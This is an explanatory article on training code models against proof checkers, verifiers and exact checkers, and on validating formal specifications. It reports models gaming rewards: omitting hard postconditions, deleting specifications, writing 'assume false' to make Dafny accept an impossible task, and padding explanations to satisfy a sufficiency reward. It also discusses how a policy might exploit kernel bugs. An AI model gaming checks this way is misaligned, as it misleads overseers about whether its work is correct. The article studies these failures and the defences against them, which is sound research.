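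The usual defence is to check each proof with several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that one version is unlikely to share another's bug. This works well against accidents but less well against an attacker. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, did not have the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", but it had a different one, and Kumar built a proof that exploited both. Still, if the reward requires every kernel to accept a proof, a policy gets nothing for a false proof that only some of them accept.

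Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. This is mildly reassuring, but a policy in training makes many attempts and is reinforced for whatever the kernel accepts. If it exploits a bug by chance, training could make the exploit more common.

Breitner's answer was a kernel with its own correctness proof. Under his supervision, Claude wrote con-leche, a Lean kernel written in Lean, and proved that everything the kernel accepts is true in a model built from set theory. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports that con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel when it checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. A bug in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into Rust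 as con-ron, with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm.

The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, for the same reason that S can't prove `wary_count` correct. The verification is also circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only if the proof happened to trigger it.

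### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026).

They worked through four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier. The questions were whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. The statement was a short definition already in Mathlib that experts had examined, so Alpöge had no control over it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file. Two tools confirmed that the theorem in the file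 matched Mathlib's statement. Several kernels then checked the export, which contains only the proof and no code that could interfere with them.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Nanoda accepted the export, which is about 62 gigabytes, in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads, and con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. Con-leche checked roughly 1,400 lines of source per thread per second, so a thousand-line proof would take less than a second at that rate. These times exclude compilation, which needs far more computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile an earlier Anthropic proof of 13 million lines, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. De Moura also says that the external kernels cannot yet handle the billion-line libraries that people are now proposing,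 and need a way to check only what is new.

Some checks stopped without a verdict. Lean4lean, another independent kernel, hit its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the whole proof because they did not support one of its data types. A code reward would have had to score each of these incomplete checks as a rejection, although the proof was valid.

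The official kernel's progress is less clear. The joint statement lists it among the kernels that checked the export. But ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reported a day later that two of Sutherland's runs with the official kernel were still going, although that kernel had already accepted every module separately. Breitner's account of 3 December mentions no problem with the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is not evidence for or against the Lean check.

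The proof also covers the version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which Miller's primality test relies on. Someone would still have to formalise the argument that the hypothesis implies the test is correct, but a policy could then submit Miller's program with a complete proof.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no mathematician can "confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct". That is true, since some trusted base always remains, but expert review doesn't provide full certainty either. After four years reviewing the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, a panel of twelve referees said only that they were 99% sure it was correct. The association also complains that nobody understands the new proof, which matters greatly in mathematics. A code reward depends only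 on correctness, though understanding may also matter to whoever maintains the program later.

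## What models learn when the reward is an exact checker or a proof checker

Researchers have trained several models against program verifiers, and one group trained a model while an exact checker scored every sample. In most of these experiments, the models earned reward for bad work. They rarely needed to exploit a flaw in the proof checking, because it was easier to change what had to be proved.

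### When the model writes the specification

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write specifications for existing code. The model receives a bare Dafny program and has to return it with preconditions (what the program may assume about its inputs), postconditions (what it guarantees about its output) and loop invariants. Most of the 20,000 training programs were translated automatically from Python, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications. At first, the reward had one part for compiling and one for passing Dafny's verifier.

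The models learned to leave out of their specifications whatever Dafny might fail to prove. During training, the share of verified programs rose, while the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference kept falling. For the method `CountOnes`, for example, a model could write the postcondition `total ≤ x`. Dafny can prove this with a simple invariant, because a number never has more 1 bits than its value. But a method that always returns 0 also satisfies it, so a model could get the reward for a postcondition that says almost nothing about the program.

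Yan and colleagues responded with a "subset reward", which compares the model's specification with the reference. Write G for the model's conditions and R for the reference conditions. Dafny has to prove two implications:

- R_pre ⇒ G_pre
- R_pre ⇒ (G_post ⇒ R_post)

The first stops the model from excluding difficult inputs. A precondition of x = 0 fails, because the reference allows every non-negative integer. The second stops weak postconditions. A postcondition of total ≤ x fails, because it allows a total of 2 when x is 2, but the right count is 1. The model must also get its program through Dafny. Otherwise it could write "false" as the postcondition, which implies every other statement, although no program that returns can satisfy it.

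The decline stopped with the subset reward, though a slightly smaller share of programs verified. On 300 harder programs, each assembled from several functions, the 14-billion-parameter model produced verified specifications for 14.0% after reinforcement learning, compared with 8.3% after supervised training alone. Some models also wrote postconditions they had not seen. Given 128 attempts per program, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote at least one new and meaningful postcondition for about 8% of programs.

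The subset reward is only as strict as its reference specification, which here came from another language model, Claude. If Claude wrote a weak specification, the policy can earn the full reward with an equally weak one. A designer who already has a good reference specification can avoid this problem by not letting the policy write its own.

### A fixed specification and an audit

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, by George Ma and colleagues at UC Berkeley and AWS, takes that approach. The policy receives a specification, which it must return unchanged, and writes the program and its proof annotations. It has up to 20 turns, in which it can run the verifier, read which proof obligations failed, execute the program and submit again. The best submission counts, and its score is

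s = Ω − 1 (if it fails the audit) − 3 (if it contains a forbidden proof shortcut) + 2 (if it verifies and passes the audit)

Ω, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the weighted share of proof obligations that the verifier could prove. The training system counts the obligations in each category before the policy writes anything, so the policy can't raise Ω by adding trivial ones. In code generation, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety conditions 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25.

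A complete proof scores between 2 and 3, and a legitimate partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the policy changed the specification scores between −1 and 0. A program that uses a forbidden shortcut scores −2 or less, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

The audit extracts each clause of the specification from the submission and compares it with the original, ignoring formatting. It also searches for constructs that make a verifier accept a statement without proof, such as assumptions, axioms and directives to skip part of the program.

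Logged episodes show why both the Dafny check and the audit are necessary. In one, the model had to add invariants to a method that removes odd numbers from an array. Its third submission was an essentially empty program, so Dafny had nothing to prove and reported success. The audit detected that the specification was missing, and the submission scored −0.6. On the next turn, the model restored the program and proved it.

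In another episode, the task was to write a method that takes any x and y more than 2 apart and returns a whole number whose square lies strictly between them. This is impossible because no such number exists for 4 and 8. The model worked this out and wrote `assume false`, which tells Dafny to take a contradiction as given, and Dafny reported that it had proved every obligation. The score was −3, but it would have been +3 without the audit. In the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass, but it reached its length limit before submitting anything.

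Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on model size. That share fell in every DafnyBench run, to near zero for the largest model (35 billion parameters). For code generation on SWE-Proof, the share that failed ended at 0.4%.

Not all of these failures were attempts to cheat. When the task is only to add annotations, the audit also rejects a model for rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop, and the empty program may have been a mistake. The low final rates should be read with some caution, because the audit searches for shortcuts using a list of known constructs. If a policy found a shortcut that wasn't on the list, it would pass the audit and count as a success. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this search is only as strong as its list. Comparing specifications doesn't have this weakness, because the original is known.

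### What the models learned from the verifier

Ma and colleagues compared their reward with two other training methods on DafnyBench. "Annotations only" means the model received a correct program and had to write only the proof annotations.

| Training of the 35-billion-parameter model | Annotations only | Program and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised training on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
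| Reward of 1 for a full proof, 0 otherwise | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Obligation-based reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The obligation-based reward can rank a group of attempts that all fail, which the all-or-nothing reward can't do. This made little difference when the model was given the program, with a gap of only two tasks out of 129 between the two rewards. When the model also had to write the program, the gap was 28 out of 124. Ma and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint as measured on the held-out tasks themselves, which inflates the figures slightly, but not enough to explain a gap of 28 tasks.

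Part of the final score comes from a second model, which Ma and colleagues trained only to write annotations and then froze. It rewrites the annotations of each submission, and the better of the two versions counts. Without the second model, the score was 88.7%. Using it does not weaken the reward, because the rewritten version must pass the same verifier and audit.

The skill partly carried over to another language. On a set of Rust tasks checked by Verus, a verifier not used in training, the share of programs with complete proofs rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. Smaller models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, gained less, improving by 8 to 10 percentage points on DafnyBench code generation.

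On SWE-Proof the rate rose from 56.3% to 100%, but the perfect score is less certain because it may come from only 32 tasks. The paper reports 109 held-out tasks, yet no whole number of tasks out of 109 comes to 56.3%. The 35-billion-parameter model's rates on this task, and on writing annotations for SWE-Proof, all fit a set of 32.

For annotation tasks, the reward also tests whether the model's annotations establish the same intermediate facts as a reference proof. For `CountOnes`, it would insert total + Bits(n) = Bits(x) as a separate statement at the top of the loop, and the verifier would have to prove it from the model's own invariants. If the fact were inserted as an extra invariant instead, it could be used in its own proof, because a verifier may assume an invariant when it checks that a loop iteration preserves it. Ma and colleagues tested this with programs that had only trivial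 invariants. These programs passed most of the checks when the facts were inserted as invariants, but only about a third as many when the facts were separate statements.

The partial credit for code generation has a similar weakness, which Ma and colleagues don't discuss. In one of their logged episodes, an incorrect program scored higher than a correct one. The task was to find two numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. The model first submitted a method that works only on sorted arrays, with loop invariants that Dafny could not prove. It scored 1.0, the highest score possible without a complete proof. Two turns later, the model submitted a correct search with too few annotations, which scored 0.67 before the second model completed the proof.

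The wrong program scored higher because a verifier assumes a loop's invariants when it checks the code after the loop, so a false invariant can make the postcondition provable. The invariant fails its own check, but that doesn't lower the score if the task had no invariants to count at the start. By the same rule, a Dafny version of `count_64` with the false invariant total = Bits(x) would score 1.0. The bonus still ranks complete proofs first, and the percentages in the table count only those. The weakness can therefore make training favor worse failed attempts over better ones, but it doesn't cause a wrong program to pass as verified.

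Each training run of the largest model took about a week on 32 graphics processors. Verification hardly slowed training down, because the checks ran while the model was generating other programs. Ma and colleagues stopped each Dafny check after 30 seconds and each Nagini check after 90, and counted a timeout as a failure.

### Verified programs with failing patches

In the SWE-Proof experiments described so far, the policy wrote and proved only a Python model of each fix. In a further experiment, it also had to repair the actual project, and the project's hidden tests graded the patch. The policy had no access to the network or to later commits, and grading used a fresh copy of the project. These measures close off the leaks that the Qwen Team found.

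The share of fully verified programs rose from 76.1% to a peak of 88.1%, and the share of patches that passed the tests rose from 59.6% to a peak of 72.5%. The two peaks come from different evaluations. In the evaluation where 72.5% of patches passed (79 of 109), 87.2% of programs verified (95 of 109), so for at least 16 issues the policy proved its program correct but submitted a patch that failed the tests.

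Those proofs may all be valid, but they are about the model program, and the reward doesn't check that the patch behaves like that program. In a run without the annotation model, the share of verified programs rose from 84.4% to 89.9%. The share of passing patches started at 62.4%, reached 68.8%, and ended at 63.3%. Each evaluation has a standard error of about four points, so the run is not good evidence that the patches improved.

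The tests are also an imperfect measure. They come from SWE-bench Verified, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found that 28.5% of the benchmark's tasks accept an incorrect patch. The true share of correct patches could therefore be lower than 72.5%, or higher if the tests also reject correct ones.

### Measuring the damage with an exact checker

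In most experiments, nobody knows the true score of every sample or can say exactly how much harm a flawed reward does. Arunkumar and colleagues solved this by choosing a small finite task that does not involve writing programs. A list of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The features have 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a computer can tabulate the decision for every one. The model must explain a decision by naming the features that caused it.

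A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision regardless of the values of the other features. A sufficient set is a minimal reason if no smaller subset of it is sufficient. With ten features, the checker has only 1,024 sets to test for each combination of feature values, so it can find every minimal reason.

Suppose a rule blocks any action that sends a secret to an outside domain, and these two features are the only minimal reason. The true score combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to a minimal reason, with recall R, the share of a minimal reason that the model cited:

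F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Naming just the two features gives a score of 1. Naming all ten gives P = 0.2 and R = 1, so the score is 1/3. (Long explanations and wrong decisions also lose points.)

The checker is exact because every case can be checked, just as running a bit counter on all 256 integers from 0 to 255 shows whether it is correct for that range. Test suites are not exact, and an exact checker for programs in a general-purpose language is impossible, although Arunkumar and colleagues write that checkers for mathematics and code are already exact.

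They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on the exact reward and on flawed versions of it, while the exact checker scored every sample. The model's true score before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Reward used in training | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Are the cited features sufficient? | 0.667 and 0.639 |
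| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Is the stated decision right? | 0.714 |
| Exact formula, but misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Exact formula, but with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| A language model extracts the cited features | 0.865 |

The model trained for sufficiency learned to name more features, because adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. In one run, the average number of features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the sufficiency reward ended at 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. The average loss compared with training on the exact reward was 0.218.

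Rewarding only the right decision did less harm, although this reward doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps every sample in a group got the same score and there was no training signal. A missing rule did little damage because the checker still ranked most explanations correctly.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software, models and settings. The true score ended below that of the exact-reward run every time, by more than two standard errors in seven cases, but the loss was only 0.017 to 0.096. They tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for it. We can therefore be fairly confident that this reward does harm, but we don't know how much.

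They also found that rewards that overestimate quality did more damage than rewards that underestimate it, at the same rate of ranking errors. The ratio was 2.3 in the first set of runs and 3.2 in the second, with wide intervals (1.7 to 7.3 and 1.0 to 10.5). Overestimates resemble false acceptances, so the result gives some support to preferring false rejections, though it comes from a single kind of task.

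Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the trained models on 80 decisions from real access policies that the models had never seen. The model that had learned to name too many features got an F₁ of 0.779, the highest of any version, though the differences were within the margin of error. It named nearly every relevant feature, which outweighed its poor precision. Calculating a score exactly doesn't help if the formula fails to penalise the behaviour the designer wanted to avoid.

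### A game that rewards demonstrated differences

Proving that two programs are equivalent is hard, but a single input can show that they differ. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) presents a training method based on this fact. One model, called Alice, receives a program P and writes a variant Q, along with an input on which the two behave differently. The checker runs both programs on that input to confirm the difference. Another model, Bob, then sees P and Q and has to find an input on which they differ. Bob wins if it succeeds, and otherwise Alice wins. If P is `count_ones`, Alice could offer `count_64` with the input 2⁶⁴, and Bob would have to notice that the loop in `count_64` stops after 64 passes.

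Miceli Barone and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on examples from the game instead of using reinforcement learning. After seven rounds of training for Alice and one for Bob, Bob solved 91.67% of puzzles based on unfamiliar programs, up from 88.37%. The effect on other tasks was small. Accuracy rose from 82.43% to 82.51% at recognising security fixes in Python projects and from 55.23% to 55.60% at spotting defects in C and C++ code.

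They write that the checker "stays sound however strong the players become". If both programs halt with different outputs, they certainly differ. But the checker also has to handle programs that don't halt, so it stops each run after a random time between 2.5 and 5.5 seconds and treats a timeout as an output. The random limit prevents Alice from writing a Q that waits just long enough to exceed a known limit. It doesn't help with the bit counter that first counts down from n². On the input 1,000,000 this program exceeds any limit in the range, so the checker would count it as different from `count_ones`, although the two are equivalent. The checker is therefore sound only if being much slower counts as a difference.

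An early version of the checking code mistakenly tested whether two outputs were the same object in memory instead of whether they had the same value. In Python, two lists with identical contents are normally separate objects, so equal outputs could count as different. The code also failed to reject inputs that were invalid for the original program. As a result, some of the training puzzles had no real difference to find.

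GPT-4.1 nano trained on the faulty data scored 7.40% on a benchmark about swapped function names, against 2.80% without that training. After the correction, the trained model scored 2.50%. On the security fixes, the model trained on the faulty data did worse than the model without that training. Miceli Barone and colleagues reported the 7.40% figure in the version of their paper they submitted for review and corrected it later.

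### Does undecidability give the generator endless work?

In the game, P and Q always differ, and Bob only has to find an input that shows it. If he instead had to decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, no algorithm could always answer correctly, so for any algorithm he used, Alice could in principle find a pair it gets wrong. Compiler writers call this kind of result a full-employment theorem, because it means that a better compiler can always be written.

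Miceli Barone and colleagues prove that this is still impossible in general without a time limit. From any program M they build two programs:

- P on input 0 runs M and then returns 1. On every other input it loops forever.
- Q on input 0 returns 1. On any other input x it does what P does on x − 1.

If M halts, both return 1 on input 0, and they differ only on input 1, where P loops forever and Q returns 1. If M never halts, they differ only on input 0, where P runs M forever. On all other inputs both loop forever. So an algorithm that could always find an input on which P and Q differ would solve the halting problem.

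The proof no longer works if runs have a time limit. Every run then ends in an output or a timeout, so Bob could run both programs on 0, 1, 2 and so on until the results differ, which must happen eventually because a differing input exists. Miceli Barone and colleagues recognise this and reply that Bob's computing time can be limited too. If Alice always has more resources than Bob, and both limits keep growing, she can keep producing harder puzzles. But her advantage then comes from the difference in resources, and undecidability no longer guarantees it.

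Hard puzzles also need not be useful. Alice could pick a secret input and write a Q that differs from P only on inputs with the same cryptographic hash, a puzzle that neither Bob nor a solver could solve. Bob learns only from puzzles it solves, so a supply of these would stop its training. Miceli Barone and colleagues suggest asking Alice for puzzles that Bob solves about 30% of the time, though in their experiments Alice never became strong enough to make this necessary.

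A later version of the game, by Poon and Miceli Barone (2026), also rewards correct claims that two programs are equivalent. As Miceli Barone and colleagues describe it, a claim of equivalence needs a proof in Liquid Haskell, a verifier for Haskell programs, while a claim of difference still needs an input that shows the difference. The equivalence proofs produced most of the improvement in reasoning about code, and the examples of differing programs mainly added training data. Since equivalence is undecidable even for programs that always halt, some equivalent pairs will have no proof that the verifier accepts. The method has to leave these pairs out rather than mislabel them, so it loses some training data.

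### Where the failures came from

One way to classify these failures is to ask whether a perfect checker for the stated task would have prevented them. If not, the fault is in the specification or in an assumption about what it applies to.

| Failure | Source |
|---|---|
| Weak specifications that Dafny verifies | specification |
| Submissions that delete or change the specification | specification |
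| Naming too many features | specification: the reward measured sufficiency |
| A verified program with a failing patch | trusted base: the assumption that the program describes the patch |
| `assume false` | trusted base, after an impossible specification |
| Equal outputs counted as different | trusted base |
| A slow program counted as different from an equivalent fast one | undecidability |
| Correct programs without an accepted proof | partly undecidability |

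Only the last two involve undecidability. In the game, the designer can remove the first by counting any program that exceeds the time limit as different. When a proof is missing, a policy can lose reward for correct work but can't gain reward for wrong work. Proofs were also usually missing for a more ordinary reason than undecidability. Ma and colleagues found that the most common failure was running out of turns, and that the mid-sized models often wrote correct invariants but didn't finish the proof in time.

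No policy in these experiments was reported to have exploited a bug in a verifier or its solver. That is limited reassurance, because Ma and colleagues' audit would not have detected such an exploit. The audit searches the submission for forbidden constructs and otherwise relies on Dafny's verdict, so a false proof accepted because of a solver bug would have counted as a success. Such bugs are a real possibility, as the errors in Lean's kernel show.

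## Whether the specification says what was wanted

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, therefore argues that validating specifications is the central bottleneck for reliable AI-written code. On this view, undecidability matters little because it only means that some correct programs go unrewarded, whereas a wrong specification leads to bad programs being rewarded even when the checker is sound. Tan saw this in Dafny training, where a rise in reward from 2.2% to 58.1% was partly due to weak specifications.

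The view fits proof-based rewards well but test-based rewards less well, because a good specification can still come with too few tests, as `count_64` showed.

### What the bit-counting proof leaves open

The Dafny proof of `CountOnes` covers only non-negative integers, and the specification doesn't define the correct answer for a negative one. The Python version, `count_ones`, returns 0 for −5 because its loop never starts. Python's built-in `bit_count` ignores the sign and returns 2. A C program that stores −5 in 32 bits would usually count 31, since only one of those bits is 0.

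The specification also sets no limit on running time. The bit counter that first counts down from n² therefore has an equally valid proof, although it would take more than a day on the input 1,000,000 at ten million passes a second.

A specification can also leave out side effects. By default, Dafny lets a method print text that its specification doesn't mention, so a bit counter that has been proved correct could still write every input to a log, including secret keys. Even if the counter logs nothing, the loop that clears the lowest 1 bit makes one pass per 1 bit, so anyone who can time it precisely may learn the count.

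A designer can close these gaps by specifying the input range, a step limit and a ban on printing, but has to think of them first. A similar gap let the copied patches pass in the Qwen Team's experiments, because the tests checked only what a patch did, not where it came from.

### Why no checker can compare a specification with a wish

Lahiri gives the example request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user may want [1, 2, 3, 4] and another [1, 3, 4]. Suppose a checker must decide from the request and a formal specification whether the specification matches what the user meant. Both users typed the same words, so the checker gives both the same verdict, and that verdict is wrong for one of them.

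This argument doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, and it would still apply if the language or the inputs were restricted. The user could add a precise rule, but that rule would be another specification, which also might not match what the user wanted. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

Asking the user can take little effort, though. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and has the user judge those outputs. For "find the shared elements from two lists", the user might have to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the rate at which they judged AI-written code correctly from 40% to 84%.

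### Testing a specification

Known right and wrong outputs can expose a bad specification before anyone writes a program. Here are five bad specifications for bit counting, where Bits(x) is the true count:

| Allowed inputs | Required output | Effect | Example that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | any non-negative integer | accepts wrong programs | permits the wrong output 4 for 13 |
| 0 ≤ x < 2⁶⁴ | Bits(x) | accepts `count_64` | excludes the valid input 2⁶⁴ |
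| x > 0 and x < 0 | Bits(x) | accepts every program | excludes the valid input 13 |
| x ≥ 0 | Bits(x), and more than 0 | rejects every program | forbids the right output 0 for 0 |
| any integer | Bits of x without its sign | rejects `count_ones` | includes the invalid input −5 |

Researchers call these properties soundness and completeness, but they don't use the terms consistently. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour, while *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls it sound if it accepts only correct behaviour.

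A proof that some program meets the specification and always halts rules out the contradiction in the fourth row. It doesn't rule out the flaws in the first three rows, which make proofs easier.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often verified programs have flawed specifications. It examined 7,081 Rust programs with model-written specifications that the Verus verifier had accepted. Only 104 specifications were provably empty, meaning that they excluded every input or permitted every output. But 53.5% failed at least one of three checks: for emptiness, against known examples, and against a reference specification. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a failed comparison with the reference may only mean that Verus could not find a proof. About 24% had a concrete counterexample or were provably empty. In one example, the task was to return a shortest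 list from a collection, but the specification required only the right length. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it permitted the answer [9].

Examples miss some flaws too. Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications, and their examples exposed 81.8% of them. One change deleted the requirement N > 0. The examples missed it because every invalid input also broke another requirement, so they recommend using invalid inputs that each break a different requirement. The examples also missed all 72 changes that required more of the output. The examples' correct outputs came from a reference program, and the programs that Verus had accepted already met the extra requirements.

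Expert review does not reliably catch faulty specifications. Lahiri describes one that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for finding the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays, but not every shared element to appear in the result, so an empty list always satisfied it. An automated test found the mistake by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected them.

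Deriving consequences from a specification also helps. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by a maintainer of the testing library Hypothesis, distinguishes a specification from the properties it should ensure. For bit counting, doubling n only adds a 0 to the end of its binary form, so Bits(2n) must equal Bits(n). A proposed definition of Bits that breaks this rule is wrong, though following the rule doesn't prove a definition correct.

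### Using a reference program as the specification

As a specification, a reference program that always halts defines an output for every input and has no contradictions, but its bugs become requirements. If the reference were `count_64`, a checker that compared outputs on 2⁶⁴ would reject `count_ones` for giving the right answer.

Testing against a reference program also turns its accidental behavior into requirements. `count_ones` returns 0 for −5, so if the tests included −5, a submission that returned 2 would fail, although nobody had decided that the answer should be 0. Some tasks also have several right answers. A program asked for two primes that add up to 10 may return 3 and 7 or 5 and 5, but it will pass only if it returns the same pair as the reference program.

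Logical specifications contain mistakes too. Wang and colleagues screened 762 reference specifications, reviewed the 61 that looked suspicious, and judged 36 of them probably defective. One, for finding the minimum of an array, did not require the result to be an element of the array. Eleven model-written specifications included that requirement, which pointed the researchers to the omission.

Such mistakes may also exist in software that people rely on. Symbolic Software (2026) claims to have found two bugs in the verified library libcrux, in its mathematical specification of the cryptographic standard ML-KEM. It made the claim during a public dispute with the library's maker, Cryspen, so independent confirmation would help.

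A designer can write both a formula and a reference program and compare them, so that a mistake goes unnoticed only if it affects both. Tan describes how Amazon Web Services does something similar for its authorisation language Cedar, testing the Rust implementation against a Lean specification.

Anthropic's FlashProve produces cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Its checking program has two versions, a fast one in C++ and a slower one in Lean, which agreed on every test proof. But according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all agree, so someone still has to read the Lean statements.

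### How well models write specifications

Agarwal and colleagues gave models 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and asked them to write formal conditions on the inputs and outputs. A specification passed only if it handled every test correctly. Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had submitted to break one another's programs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

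Including test cases that a specification should reject made a large difference. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if tested only on valid inputs and correct outputs. When asked to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong, so a language model is a poor replacement for such tests.

GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it could not specify. Agarwal and colleagues found that it had solved 153 of 187 problems in Python where its specification had failed and each input had a single right output. Since it could compute the right output for those 153, it probably had trouble stating the input conditions or expressing the rule in Verus.

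*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lets models write specifications as ordinary Python functions, so they don't need to know a verification language. The best pass rates were still only 47.0% on 2,494 self-contained problems (GPT-5-mini) and 20.2% on 500 issues from real projects (Claude Sonnet 4.5). On the self-contained problems, specifications were usually too permissive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications accepted all the right cases on 88.1% of problems but rejected all the wrong ones on only 52.8%. On real projects the pattern reversed, and specifications often rejected valid behaviour.

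About half the failures behind the low score on self-contained problems concerned the types or ranges of inputs, such as accepting text where a number belongs. These failures matter little for a code reward, because a designer who generates the test inputs can avoid those cases.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on 303 C functions. VeriFast is a verifier for programs that manipulate memory, and it needs many annotations besides the specification. Only 31.4% of the outputs verified. When the models started from a formal specification, they kept or strengthened its meaning in 97% of cases, compared with 83% when they started from an English description.

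Fan and colleagues made these comparisons by hand, with at least two people judging each one. They disagreed more than 275 times on the 909 specifications written from English descriptions, and they attribute this to ambiguity in the descriptions. They resolved the disagreements by discussion, but an automatic checker would have had no agreed answer to compare against.

### The debate over verified software

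Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring formal verification from the fringe into mainstream software engineering, and investors have since invested heavily in the idea. Axiom, which began with AI for mathematics, raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Its founder, Carina Hong, called code verification "probably the next frontier", according to *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the verification company &Truth, told Metz of The New York Times that "it is possible to do something that was not possible before".

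Some evidence supports this optimism. Inc. Russia reports that a tool built by Chuyue Sun, who later joined &Truth, and her colleagues completed a verification project for the Signal messaging protocol in half a day for under $500. A similar job had taken three specialists five months. Logical Intelligence (2026) says that its agent solved 668 of 672 problems on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. But those problems come with formal statements, so the score doesn't measure how well the agent writes specifications.

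*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) gives a more everyday example. Ochem, an executive at AdaCore, which sells verification tools, used an AI agent to update a seven-year-old proof that no longer passed the current prover. He says the agent was particularly effective because the code already contained the specifications and much of the reasoning.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein warn that developers who let AI write specifications may get a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. Both have good reason to favour proofs, since they helped verify the seL4 operating-system kernel, a landmark project in the field, and now run the verification company Proofcraft.

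Will Wilson, who heads the software-testing company Antithesis, objects that proofs do not protect against hardware faults or user mistakes. Inc. Russia reports that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects in the code through its own tests. Wilson sells an alternative to proofs, but his objection is reasonable because program proofs do not normally cover hardware or user behaviour.

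The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most of the optimists' evidence is about writing proofs, while Andronick and Klein worry about who writes the specification. If one model writes the specification, the program and the proof, the same misunderstanding can enter all three, and the verifier will accept the result.

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." This works well when the specification is much easier to judge than the program. A programmer can check the one-line definition of Bits in a minute. But Tan notes that a team of experts on one mathematical project needed a month to translate just the statement of a key theorem into Lean.

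For some software, nobody may be able to write a full specification. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Times that "you can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct". Proofs will therefore probably become routine first for components with short, stable specifications, such as sorting and cryptographic functions. They will probably become routine much later, if at all, for software such as a social network.
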